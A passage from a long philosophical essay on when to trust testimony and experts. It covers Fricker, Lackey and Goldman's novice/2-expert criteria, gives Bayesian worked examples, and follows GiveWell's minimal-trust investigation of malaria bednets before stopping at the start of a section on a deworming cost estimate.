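Even if the child did discover it, the evidence is about cats and toys, and it isn't obvious why it should carry over to cholesterol. Michaelian (2008) discusses a possible answer, which is that some generalisations need very few examples. After melting a few samples of a metal, you can be confident about the melting point of the rest, because all samples of that metal are alike in the relevant way. If statements had a similarly close connection with probable truth, checking a few could support trust in testimony generally. But statements don't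 seem to be alike in this way, since some friends who are probably excellent sources on what music they like may be terrible sources on politics.

### Evidence about one speaker

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees with Coady that nobody can show that testimony in general is reliable without relying on testimony. Children have to trust adults before they can acquire a language or a picture of the world. But she denies that reductionists need to show this. She sets out the argument against them roughly as follows:

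1. People can gain knowledge from testimony, and often do.
2. Listeners can't generally get independent evidence that a speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge from testimony only if they have a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy.
4. So they have that right.

Fricker accepts the first step and rejects the second. A listener only needs evidence about the particular speaker and statement, which is often easy to get. Even someone notoriously inaccurate about most things will know what they had for breakfast. If you have confirmed many things a colleague told you, you have a track record to go on. This isn't circular as long as the confirmation doesn't depend on the colleague's own word.

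Under this standard, called *local reductionism*, Fricker lets listeners use what they have learned from other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the view more strictly and requires reasons that don't ultimately rest on testimony. A patient who looks up a surgeon's results in a hospital register has independent evidence about the surgeon by Fricker's standard, but not by the stricter one, because the register is itself testimony.

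Critics say that even local reductionists ask too much. Three-year-olds are too young to have checked whether their parents are reliable, yet they seem to learn a great deal from them. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to their hotel also seems entitled to believe the answer. Local reductionists can reply that the traveller already has relevant knowledge, for example that people rarely have anything to gain by misdirecting tourists. The three-year-old is harder for them to explain, and Fricker later exempted young children from needing reasons of their own.

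There is also psychological evidence that people are not very good at telling when a particular statement is false, although some researchers dispute this. If paying attention to a speaker doesn't help listeners tell false statements from true ones, it gives them little evidence. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, considers conceding that listeners don't need to monitor speakers to form reliable beliefs, which he says would mean a major revision to theories of testimony. But this is mainly a problem for judging people by how they come across. Someone can check a writer's old predictions against what happened without being good at spotting liars.

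### Is trust blind?

In his 1991 paper, Hardwig wrote that trust must be "at least partially blind", but as Goldman notes, he went on to call knowledge that rests on trust blind, without the "partially". Hardwig thought people could gain knowledge by trusting experts. Goldman objects that if their trust is blind, they don't seem to have any rational justification for it. Hardwig would then have avoided scepticism about knowledge but not about justification. Goldman thinks Burge and Richard Foley also allow blind trust in a sense, since they let a listener believe a speaker they know nothing about.

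Hardwig's word "blind" fits a layperson's grasp of the physics much better than their knowledge of the physicist. They may be unable to see the evidence for relativity, but they can still find out things about the physicist. If "blind" only means that they can't assess the physics, Goldman's worry goes away. If it means that they have no reasons for choosing this physicist over a crank, it conflicts with Hardwig's own requirement of good grounds.

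Goldman uses two examples to show how much a listener's evidence about the speaker matters. In one, someone you pass on the street makes a sophisticated mathematical claim that you understand but have never considered. You should be much more willing to believe it if the speaker is a mathematics professor you know than if they are a nine-year-old. In the other, you are in a parked car with your eyes closed, and someone nearby is describing the make and colour of each passing car. It seems reasonable to believe them, but it stops seeming reasonable when you open your eyes and find that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road.

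Both sides can explain these cases, so the cases don't settle the dispute, and Goldman doesn't claim that they do. A reductionist will say that you have evidence for the professor's reliability and against the child's. A non-reductionist will say that you started with a right to believe the speaker, that learning about the professorship gave you more reason to believe, and that seeing the blindfold took the right away. Goldman thinks we can study how to choose between experts without settling the dispute. If two experts contradict each other, you can't use the Acceptance Principle to believe them both, so you will need to find out more about them whether or not you are a reductionist.

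People disagree more about cases where you know nothing about the speaker. Critics of non-reductionism ask whether you should believe an anonymous blogger just because you have no particular reason for doubt. Lackey imagines that aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which seems to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence that aliens lie, but it would be strange to believe the report.

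Freedman thinks the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their examples differ in what the listener stands to lose. If little depends on a claim, hearing it may be enough. But if you read that there is a blue-algae problem at the resort where you have booked a holiday, you will want to check. She concludes that the more it matters to you whether a claim is true, the more evidence you need. An alternative is that two readers of the same article have equally good evidence about the algae, but the one with the booking has more reason to look for further evidence. On either view, the reader with the booking should check.

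### Needing a reason, but a weaker one

Lackey's view lies between the two positions. She thinks a listener needs some reasons for trusting the speaker, but only enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. The speaker must also actually be reliable. On this view, you can believe the stranger who gives you directions to the hotel because you know a little about how people treat lost tourists, whereas you know nothing comparable about aliens. The weaker requirement is also easier for young children to meet, although critics doubt that such compromises escape all the old objections.

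If Lackey is right, being careful isn't always enough to make a belief justified. Suppose two travellers have the same evidence and ask two different people the way. Both get correct directions, but the second traveller's informant was guessing. Only the first traveller's belief is justified, although neither traveller did anything wrong.

Paul Faulkner also thinks listeners need a reason to believe each thing they hear, because speakers want influence while audiences want information, and their interests may not match. But he thinks trust itself can sometimes be the reason. In Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues (2012), *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust*, Guy Longworth asks how this could lead to knowledge. He borrows Kant's example of a doctor who has to treat a patient in danger without knowing the illness. The doctor judges that it is consumption because he can't think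 of a better diagnosis. He has a good reason to act on that judgment, but the need to act isn't evidence that it is correct.

Faulkner answers that trust only makes it reasonable for you to accept what the speaker says, and that your knowledge comes from the speaker's. This may describe friendships well, but it is less helpful for deciding whom to believe, because people can trust a swindler as warmly as an honest adviser.

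### How much checking does each side ask for?

The dispute is about what to believe once you have heard a claim. Mayo-Wilson separates this from any duty to look for more information, so strictly, neither side requires anyone to check anything. A reductionist who knows nothing about the woman from Spokane can have no opinion about the weather there. But most people want opinions about medicine and politics, so reductionists have to gather more evidence about their sources or accept having fewer beliefs.

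In non-reductionism, how much a listener has to do depends on what cancels the right to believe. As Fricker points out, if only evidence that the claim is false can cancel it, the listener may be gullible. If anything that raises a question about the speaker cancels it, the right is much more limited. Some non-reductionists add that listeners must stay alert for signs of trouble. With these additions, the two sides often give the same advice. For example, Karnofsky distrusts claims about what somebody said. A non-reductionist could say that he has learned a reason to doubt them, and a reductionist that he has no good reason to trust them. Both would tell him to look up the original.

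A few investigations could never show that testimony in general is reliable. Someone who has looked into bednets and two medical questions has learned very little about how reliable historians are. They may also have chosen those questions because something already seemed wrong, which would make testimony look less reliable than it is. And they have relied on the researchers who ran the original studies to report what they found.

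A few investigations can help a lot with Fricker's narrower question, though. If you check several of a writer's claims against other sources and they hold up, the writer has the kind of track record that she accepts as evidence. Karnofsky picks people to trust on subjects he hasn't studied in much the same way. Fricker warns that a generally trustworthy person may be less reliable on a notoriously tricky subject, or on one they are emotionally involved in. An investigator who checks only a writer's easier claims won't discover these weaknesses.

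## Can a layperson tell which expert to trust?

When two experts contradict each other, a layperson usually can't tell from the evidence which is right. Goldman asks whether the layperson can still have good reason to trust one more than the other, which he calls the novice/2-expert problem. His "novice" has no opinions about the subject, or none they are confident enough to rely on, and can't become an expert before they have to decide.

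The problem is an old one. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a person who pretends to be one. Scientists find this easier within their own field, because they can compare a colleague's claims with what they already know. A layperson is more like a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar facts about experts, and suggests five kinds of evidence:

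- how well each expert argues against the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge experts think of them, including any qualifications they have awarded
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

He doesn't claim that the list is complete, and he gives no formula for combining the five.

### Who argues better?

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, which belong to the expert's field and can't be assessed by a layperson. Other statements are *exoteric*, meaning a layperson can check them. An epidemiologist's claim that a study adjusted correctly for smoking is esoteric to most people, but anyone can look up her claim that the study came out in 2015. The important steps are mostly esoteric, so a layperson can rarely become convinced of the conclusion just by following the argument.

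Goldman thinks a layperson may still learn something indirectly. Suppose one expert has an answer to everything her opponent says, while he never answers her points. The layperson can't tell whether her answers are correct, but the best explanation may be that she knows more. Goldman admits that speed and fluency are much weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

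In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Thomas Grundmann describes a case in which this kind of evidence misled people. In 2019, Germans were debating whether cities should ban diesel cars to keep nitrogen oxides below the legal limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. The German Society for Pneumology had concluded from 400 scientific papers that even levels below the limit harm elderly and ill people. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, published a reply with 113 other signatories, most of them doctors. He argued that smokers inhale concentrations a million times higher and would die within months if the society were right.

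Köhler then met the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a television talk show. Köhler was quick-witted and seemed to have common sense on his side, while Wichmann spoke awkwardly and cited numbers and many studies. Both were professors, and the audience didn't know what to think. Grundmann says a look at Wikipedia would have helped. Wichmann was researching the effects of nitrogen oxides, and most scientists in the field shared his view. Köhler ran a hospital and had written a textbook on lung medicine, but had never done research on nitrogen oxides.

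Grundmann doubts that debate performance deserves much weight. Goldman's test may work a little better in a written exchange, where charm counts for less and readers can more easily notice when someone ignores an objection. But readers still have to tell a good answer from a bad one, and Levy argues in a reply to Hrishikesh Joshi that laypeople can't do this on expert questions.

### When do more experts count for more?

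Goldman shows that whether two experts who agree are better evidence than one depends on how they came to agree. Suppose a reader has no idea about the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the odds start at 1 to 1. An expert who is right 80% of the time says yes. She would say this 80% of the time if the answer were yes and 20% if it were no, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The odds of yes become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a second expert, just as good, independently says yes, the reader multiplies by 4 again and gets 16 to 1, or about 94%.

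Suppose the second expert always copies the first. Once she says yes, he will say yes whether or not the claim is true, so his likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A thousand copiers wouldn't change the odds either. Goldman compares them to a guru's slavish followers, or to people who pass on the same rumour.

In general, for two experts X and Y:

odds after both = odds before × [Pr(X says yes | true) ÷ Pr(X says yes | false)] × [Pr(Y says yes | X says yes, true) ÷ Pr(Y says yes | X says yes, false)]

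Y adds support only if the last ratio is greater than 1. Y can add nothing even if he copies X only some of the time. If Y repeats 40% of what X says, equally often when X is right and when X is wrong, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, or 1. Many real experts will fall between copying and full independence. Suppose Y copies X half the time and otherwise makes up his own mind, with 80% accuracy. Y will agree with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong. The ratio is then 1.5, which raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%.

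Experts can be partly independent even if they talk to each other. Expert Y might do a separate experiment, or might check expert X's reasons for mistakes. In both cases, Y could have noticed if X was wrong. But two people who never speak may have learned the same mistake from the same teacher. Jack Wright distinguishes experts who decide for themselves from experts who have different perspectives, and argues that both kinds of independence make a mistaken consensus less likely.

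So a minority can deserve more trust than a majority. If two independent experts say yes, the odds are 16 to 1. If ten others say no, but nine of them are copying the tenth, they count as one expert and bring the odds down to 4 to 1, which still makes yes 80% likely. Goldman's own example is creationism. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't expect a layperson who knew how the two groups form their beliefs to side with the creationists.

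David Coady (not C. A. J. Coady, who wrote about testimony) agrees in *When experts disagree* (2007) that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he thinks an opinion can sometimes add evidence even if it isn't independent. He argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing.

Someone who copies an expert's beliefs without thinking about the question can still give a reader evidence that she is right, because his choice of whom to copy may reflect how good she is. Suppose a reader thinks an expert is equally likely to be good, which means right 90% of the time, or useless, which means right 50% of the time. The reader should expect her to be right 70% of the time. Then the reader learns that one of her former students believes whatever she says. If 80% of good experts and only 20% of useless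 ones have such a student, there is now an 80% chance that she is good. The chance that she is right rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

Goldman could reply that the student's choice is evidence about the expert, and that once a layperson has taken that choice into account, the student's agreement on this particular question adds nothing. That is correct, but a layperson may learn of the choice only by noticing the agreement. Coady also draws on economists' work on *information cascades*, in which people decide one after another and copy earlier decisions instead of using their own evidence. If a second student follows the expert only because the first one does, the layperson learns nothing new from the second student's agreement. Coady therefore gives only a qualified defence of trusting the side with more supporters.

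### Credentials and conflicts of interest

Goldman treats degrees and professional qualifications as another form of agreement. The people who award them have judged that the candidate knows the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A school of astrology could do this too, so a credential is only as good as the field behind it. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had plenty of credentials but very doubtful expertise. People can also keep their credentials after losing their good judgment. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

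Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it makes sense to believe the other, all else being equal. Interests can also distort the opinions of sincere people. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. The study found that 38% of reports on research sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% when drug companies were the sponsors.

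Suppose that both groups studied similar drugs and that half of the drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion. Even if the company-sponsored researchers never criticised a good drug, they criticised at most 10% of the bad ones, whereas the others could have criticised up to 76%. A reader would then learn almost nothing from the absence of criticism in a company-sponsored study. But the two groups may have studied different drugs, because companies might sponsor research mainly on drugs they already expect to do well. That would explain part of the gap without any distortion.

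This kind of evidence is also less useful when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field shares a bias. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may all exaggerate how strong their evidence is, which also makes their agreement less informative. As Grundmann points out, finding no sign of bias doesn't show that someone is an expert, because plenty of honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject.

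### Waiting for the eclipse

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. A layperson who can't assess an expert's claims when they are made can sometimes count how many were correct later, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only someone with specialised knowledge can say today whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see. Laypeople can check earlier predictions in the same way once their dates have passed.

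If someone keeps making such predictions correctly, a layperson can infer that they have some special knowledge without learning what it is. Similarly, most people can't say what will fix a broken air conditioner, but they can see whether it runs after the engineer's visit. Guessing is unlikely to explain an expert's success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands. Once laypeople have identified a few experts this way, they can place some trust in the people those experts trained or recommend.

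A track record can still mislead. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one will probably get all ten right, and that person may be the only one who becomes famous. Mercier (2026) points out that solving one easy problem or failing one hard one is weak evidence of how competent someone is, because both are common. Laypeople can also sometimes check only part of an expert's work. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, observes that drivers can tell whether their new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right that they needed them.

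Often there is no usable record. Jurors, for example, can't research the past performance of expert witnesses. Grundmann adds that fields such as history, mathematics and philosophy don't make such predictions, and that scientists often test theirs in laboratories, with results laypeople can't understand. He thinks laypeople should instead start by trusting science as an institution that usually selects competent people, and then go by what most scientists in the relevant field believe. In his view, they should stop deferring if they learn that something has gone badly wrong, as when the Soviet Union suppressed genetics under Lysenko.

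### Do the criteria only extend trust?

Levy argued in 2022 that laypeople shouldn't try to settle expert questions themselves, and he has since argued that Goldman's criteria can't do what Goldman wants. He accepts that they are the right things to look at and that people do look at them. But he argues that in the disputes where people most need help, using the criteria well takes expertise that a layperson lacks.

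Levy's argument is most persuasive about agreement among experts. Their agreement should count for more only if they are independent enough, yet scientists have to depend on one another, as Hardwig's physicists did. A biologist may reasonably ignore a line of research because others in her field have given up on it. How much of this deference is healthy varies by field, and Levy thinks only someone who knows a field well can tell when its members defer too much.

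Much depends on this judgment. If ten independent experts, each right 80% of the time, all say yes, the odds are more than a million to 1. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that nine of them just copied the tenth, the odds fall to about 4.5 to 1, barely better than for a single expert. They fall this far because ten independent experts would all say yes only about 11% of the time even if the answer were yes, so unanimity is itself a sign of copying. If the reader thinks there is only a 1% chance of copying, the odds are about 57 to 1, or 98%. The more a reader already trusts the experts to be independent, the more the reader can learn from their agreement.

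Levy makes a similar case about the other criteria by comparing the layperson to an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert who judges a question in someone else's field. Philosophers generally regard trespassers as unreliable. If even experts judge badly outside their own field, a layperson is unlikely to do better at judging which side has the sounder funding, deference or predictions. Experts themselves can't always assess a track record. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, but other evidence suggests that overall deaths tend to fall in a recession, and nobody has resolved the conflict.

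In his view, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a journal will trust a finding it publishes. Grundmann's advice to the German television audience fits this description. Viewers who looked up the two men would have had to trust Wikipedia and assume that research on nitrogen oxides is a better qualification than long experience of treating lungs.

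Levy's claim that people already use such criteria has some psychological support. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, find clear parallels between Goldman's list and how people generally assess what others tell them. People consider whether a source has been right before, whether most others agree, and whether the source has a reason to be careful. But Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also think Goldman idealises his novices as competent and unbiased, when ample evidence shows that people systematically depart from these standards.

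### The test of climate science

Philosophers have reached opposite conclusions about how well the criteria work for climate change. According to Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that anyone with internet access and basic research skills could reliably work out whom to believe. They could discover, for example, that climate change deniers avoid peer review. She also ranks people by expertise, from those with an undergraduate degree up to active researchers who have won major grants and awards.

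Levy replies that the deniers have an answer to each criterion:

- They have skilled debaters of their own.
- They say that climate scientists agree because of groupthink.
- They say that scientists depend on grants and prestige, and so have interests too.
- They could point to the credentials of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.
- They claim that someone has manipulated the temperature record, so a sceptical reader can't use it to check old forecasts.

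Levy thinks these answers are bad, and he says that some of the people who promote them are dishonest. But he argues that a person who doesn't know whom to trust can't tell this.

A layperson could at least notice how many things must be true for the deniers to be right. Suppose a layperson thinks there is a 30% chance each that groupthink explains the consensus, that money has corrupted the field, and that the temperature record is false. If these possibilities are independent, the chance that all three are true is under 3%. But if the layperson suspects that one corrupt establishment is behind everything, the chance could be as high as 30%. So this reasoning works well for people with isolated doubts but badly for people who distrust scientific institutions as a whole, roughly as Levy would predict.

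His pessimism may come partly from his choice of cases. He is interested in disputes that persist, and he says that where a track record is easy to read, people have usually used it already and the dispute has ended. If so, the criteria look weak partly because his cases leave out the disputes they settled. Anyone can see the sun go dark on the day an astronomer predicted without trusting a university or a journal, so in such cases a track record can create trust as well as extend it. It is harder to say how far that trust should carry over from astronomers to climate modellers, and laypeople are again badly placed to judge.

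In a reply to Levy listed on PhilPeople, Doan Vu Duc, Quentin Hiernaux and Olivier Sartenaer argue that his view commits him to radical scepticism about whether laypeople can learn anything from experts. Levy answers in *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) that they have misread him. He believes that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts and that this knowledge can be rationally justified. He only denies that the criteria are its foundation.

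That leaves Levy closer to Goldman than he first appears, since Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". Both allow that a person who already trusts good institutions can use the criteria to choose well. They differ more about people who trust bad ones. Levy advises these people to "trust well", but admits that this may not be very useful advice. He would rather change their surroundings, so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are easier to notice than charlatans. Miriam Solomon, in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, expects more of laypeople, who she thinks can and should critically evaluate how experts reach a consensus.

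### Karnofsky's ideal person to trust

Karnofsky bases most of his belief in climate change on who is on each side and how they argue, which resembles the first few items on Goldman's list. When he describes the ideal person to trust on a topic, however, he mentions neither credentials nor agreement. He looks for someone who:

- is obsessively dedicated to the topic and has spent a huge amount of time learning about it
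- tends to do their own minimal-trust investigations of it
- looks at problems from several angles, and so takes an interest in nearly every school of thought

For baseball predictions, for example, he would prefer someone who both studies advanced statistics and watches a huge number of games over someone who does only one.

The second quality fits Goldman's point about independence. A person who goes back to the original studies may catch other people's mistakes, so agreement from that person is stronger evidence than agreement from someone who repeats the usual view. The third quality may help for the same reason. Dedication is a less reliable sign, because astrologers and conspiracy theorists can be obsessive too. Karnofsky presents the profile as an intuition he has developed over time, and he offers no test of whether people who fit it are right more often.

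Joaquin Murcia, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested adding incentives to be truthful about the topic as a fourth quality. His example of someone without them was a person who recommends a brand that sponsors them. The addition is close to Goldman's criterion of interests and biases. It fills an obvious gap, but it can conflict with dedication, because someone who has spent decades on a subject will often earn their living from it. Murcia accepts that he will sometimes trust an outsider who has investigated a topic over someone who works in it. For advice on buying a home, he might listen to a science influencer he trusts. The influencer may be more honest than an estate agent, but will probably know less about the local market.

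A layperson would also struggle to confirm some of these qualities. It is hard for someone who hasn't read the original studies to tell whether an expert who claims to have read them really has. Interest in rival schools of thought is easier to check, since a careful reader can compare the expert's account of the rivals' views with what they wrote. Karnofsky can also judge people on the part of a subject that he has investigated himself, which Goldman's novice can't do.

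## How is a minimal-trust investigation carried out?

Karnofsky finds the method hard to describe except by example. His most detailed example is GiveWell's inquiry into whether handing out insecticide-treated bednets is a cheap way to prevent malaria. The disease killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures that GiveWell cites, and most of them were young children in Africa.

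He says that people who know a little about the subject usually make the case for nets like this:

- A net over the bed keeps mosquitoes off the sleeper, and the insecticide on it repels and kills them.
- In randomised trials, which use chance to decide who gets a net, researchers found that nets reduce malaria and deaths.
- Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined the trials and concluded that nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children they protect.
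- A net costs a few dollars, so a charity that hands out nets probably saves lives very cheaply.

The usual worry is that people won't use the nets properly, or will fish with them.

### What the trials tested

Karnofsky read the whole Cochrane review and many of the trials behind it, some of which were old and hard to find. He learned that the researchers had made great efforts to ensure people used their nets, in some cases visiting daily or weekly. Charities do nothing like this today, so he couldn't assume that people who get a net from a charity will sleep under it.

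The researchers had also tested an older kind of net, which needed fresh insecticide, usually every six months, according to GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023). Charities had since moved to long-lasting nets, which are made with insecticide in or around the fibres. These might have worked better or worse than the old ones. The last trial ended in 2001, and since then malaria might have become rarer and mosquitoes might have evolved resistance to the insecticide.

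The number of lives that nets save depends partly on how much malaria there is. The figure of 5.6 lives comes from the 2018 edition of Cochrane's *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 7.6. Karnofsky did his work earlier, in about 2012. An earlier edition gave 5.5, according to the summary *Do insecticide-treated bed nets reduce deaths in children?* (2004). Cochrane's reviewers also found that nets reduced child deaths from all causes by 17%. Together, these figures imply that about 33 of every 1,000 children without nets died each year, since 5.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 33. Where only 15 of every 1,000 die, a 17% reduction would save about 2.6 lives, and fewer still if malaria caused a smaller share of the deaths.

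New trials were unlikely to help. The Cochrane review's author told GiveWell that researchers strongly agreed it would be unethical to run any more. Ashton, Bennett and colleagues likewise argue that once trials have shown that a malaria control measure works, it may be wrong to withhold it from a comparison group, so researchers need other ways to find out how well it works in routine use.

### Looking at nets in use

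Karnofsky and his colleagues therefore searched for recent data on net use, malaria rates and insecticide resistance. The data were scattered and hard to interpret. For example, many statistics on net use came from asking people, who might have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. The team tried to get the raw data and find out exactly how they were collected.

The investigators read manufacturers' product descriptions to compare the new nets with the old ones. They also visited distributions and looked at nets hanging in homes. The visits were a very imperfect way to learn, because everyone was well aware of the visitors. But the investigators noticed that people could have collected extra nets and hoarded them, and that many of the older nets had a lot of holes.

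They also asked charities for evidence. The most responsive was the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys nets for large campaigns. It could share photographs of people receiving nets and hanging them up, but it had no figures on malaria before and after a distribution, or on whether people still used their nets months or years later. AMF later began to track net use and collected some data on malaria cases, but the case data were too noisy for GiveWell to conclude much from them.

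Karnofsky came to believe that the insecticide provides most of the protection, often by killing mosquitoes after they have bitten someone. GiveWell now attributes 73% of the protection in the trials to the insecticide and 27% to the net as a barrier. This would explain how a net full of holes can still be useful.

### Circular evidence

Some people told the team that the case for nets didn't depend on the trials, because malaria had fallen wherever people had received nets. If true, this would have removed much of the worry about relying on old trials.

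GiveWell (2012) investigated the WHO's estimates of malaria deaths and found a problem. The WHO lacked reliable counts for much of Africa, so it used a model. The WHO explained in its 2012 report that the model predicted changes in cases and deaths from changes in "intervention coverage", such as the share of people with nets.

Suppose a country has 10,000 malaria deaths a year, and modellers assume that a net halves a person's risk. If 60% of the population then get nets, the modellers will estimate 7,000 deaths, an apparent fall of 30%. But they would have estimated 7,000 even if the nets did nothing. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the apparent fall is no evidence that nets work.

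Such a model may still be useful for planning, as long as nobody uses it to test its own assumptions. Korenromp (2012) came close to doing this in *Lives saved from malaria prevention in Africa*, writing that estimates of lives saved, extrapolated from trials in the 1990s, "confirm" the substantial impact of nets. These estimates assume that the trial results still apply, so they can't confirm it.

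Some of the evidence wasn't circular. GiveWell counted 44 studies in a review of local malaria trends, of which 27 showed a decrease, 4 an increase and 13 no clear change. But governments were expanding other malaria programmes at the same time, so it was hard to tell how many of the decreases were due to nets. GiveWell also couldn't work out how the WHO decided which countries had reliable data, and the WHO report's main author indicated that many of these decisions were informal. GiveWell (2011) had earlier concluded that the national data were consistent with nets working but weren't strong evidence for it.

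GiveWell acknowledged that a malaria scholar who knew more about individual countries might reasonably be more confident. The team still knew less than the experts on this point, but it had learned enough to see that some of the most quoted figures couldn't support the claim.

### Which doubts have been settled?

Karnofsky concluded that the case for nets held up well and was fairly close to the usual summary. Most GiveWell investigations end in much more doubt. He still worried about insecticide resistance, feared that people used their nets less than the data indicated, and wanted better figures on regional malaria rates.

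There has been real progress on resistance, mostly because manufacturers have developed new nets. When Cochrane updated its review in 2018, it found three more trials, but all 23 trials in the review had still taken place between 1987 and 2001. The reviewers thought it was unclear how much resistance mattered, and didn't consider it a reason to downgrade the evidence. GiveWell is more worried about standard nets. It estimates that in Uganda the insecticide now kills only 38% as many mosquitoes in tests as it did at the time of the trials. If the insecticide's share of the protection falls in proportion and the barrier works as before, a standard net gives this fraction of its original protection:

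0.27 + 0.73 × 0.38 ≈ 0.55

The WHO has recommended nets with an additive that strengthens the usual insecticide since 2017, and nets with a second insecticide, chlorfenapyr, since 2023. In a Tanzanian trial that Jacklin Mosha and colleagues published in 2022, chlorfenapyr nets reduced malaria cases among children by more than half in the first year and by over a third in the second, compared with standard nets. GiveWell provisionally assumes that these nets make up for all the protection lost to insecticide resistance.

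There is good evidence that chlorfenapyr nets work better than standard ones where mosquitoes are resistant. How much they protect people compared with no net is less certain, because the Tanzanian trial only compared nets with other nets. *Insecticide-treated nets for the prevention of malaria* (2026), a review the WHO supported to inform its recommendations, combines evidence on the various types. In a recent press release, the publisher Taylor & Francis says that nets cut malaria cases by "up to 68%" in an analysis of 25 studies, but that is the top of the range, and the effect varied considerably from place to place.

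The doubt about net use is only partly resolved. Karnofsky thought people used their nets as intended about 60–80% of the time. GiveWell later settled on 63% by taking the 70% usage in the trials and reducing it by a tenth, a reduction that was a rough guess. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes better, more recent evidence from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). More than 80% of children under one slept under a net just after a campaign, but only about 50% did after two years and about 20% after three. GiveWell thinks this is mainly because nets wear out, so it is paying for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces. The DRC figures also depend on what families told interviewers.

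Regional malaria rates are still a weak point. Rethink Priorities reports that the WHO and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre that estimates disease rates, still rely on models for countries with a lot of malaria. The models use mostly household surveys, and Rethink Priorities has seen heavy criticism of them. GiveWell now compares several sources. GiveWell estimates in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* that such comparisons, across all its main programmes, led it to make about $34 million in grants it probably wouldn't have made otherwise, and to turn down about $14 million that it probably would have made.

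The same review revealed a problem that isn't among the doubts Karnofsky lists. GiveWell had assumed that only 5–10% of people would get nets without campaigns. It now thinks 25–30% of children under five would use nets from other sources, which makes campaigns 20–25% less cost-effective.

### Do nets work outside trials?

*Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading*, by someone who had read everything on GiveWell's website about the charity, makes a more basic objection. Its author argues that nobody who has looked for evidence that ordinary net distributions save lives has found anything convincing. GiveWell can always say that the data are too noisy, so the author asks what evidence could change GiveWell's mind.

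One commenter replied that if a net costs about $2 and saving a life costs about $5,000, it takes thousands of nets to prevent one death. An effect of that size could easily be missed in ordinary data. This is a good reason not to conclude that nets have failed, but it leaves open what evidence would show that they had.

A programme that wasn't run mainly for research had already provided some evidence. In 1992, the Gambian government carried out a national net programme, and researchers randomised which areas got treated nets. Child deaths were 25% lower in the areas that got them. Net use was fairly low, so close supervision by researchers doesn't seem to explain the result. GiveWell thought this was fairly strong evidence that the programme had worked, but couldn't say how far it applied to other countries or to the present.

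GiveWell's recent analysis of the DRC is closer to what the critic wanted. Campaigns reached different provinces at different times, so GiveWell could compare children born just after a campaign with those born just before it. According to *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*, mortality was 16% lower among children born in the year after a campaign. GiveWell's model had predicted a reduction of at most about 14%.

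The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 percentage points lower to 0.3 points higher, so this comparison alone doesn't rule out that the campaigns had no effect. The evidence is stronger when all the groups born after a campaign are tested together. If campaigns made no difference, there would be about a 2% chance of results at least this extreme (p = 0.021). Unlike the circular estimates, this analysis could have produced evidence against nets. Readers who see only the main announcement will learn that campaigns reduced the overall risk of child death, but not how uncertain the size of the reduction is. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and plans to submit it for peer review.

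### A deworming estimate that was off by a factor of about 100

Checking can also overturn a figure completely. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes this happening to a figure from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a major report from a joint project of the World Bank, the WHO and two other bodies. The relevant chapter had 18 authors, including many of the world's leading experts on intestinal worms. It put the cost of treating these worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a measure that combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. This made deworming the second most cost-effective health programme in the report.

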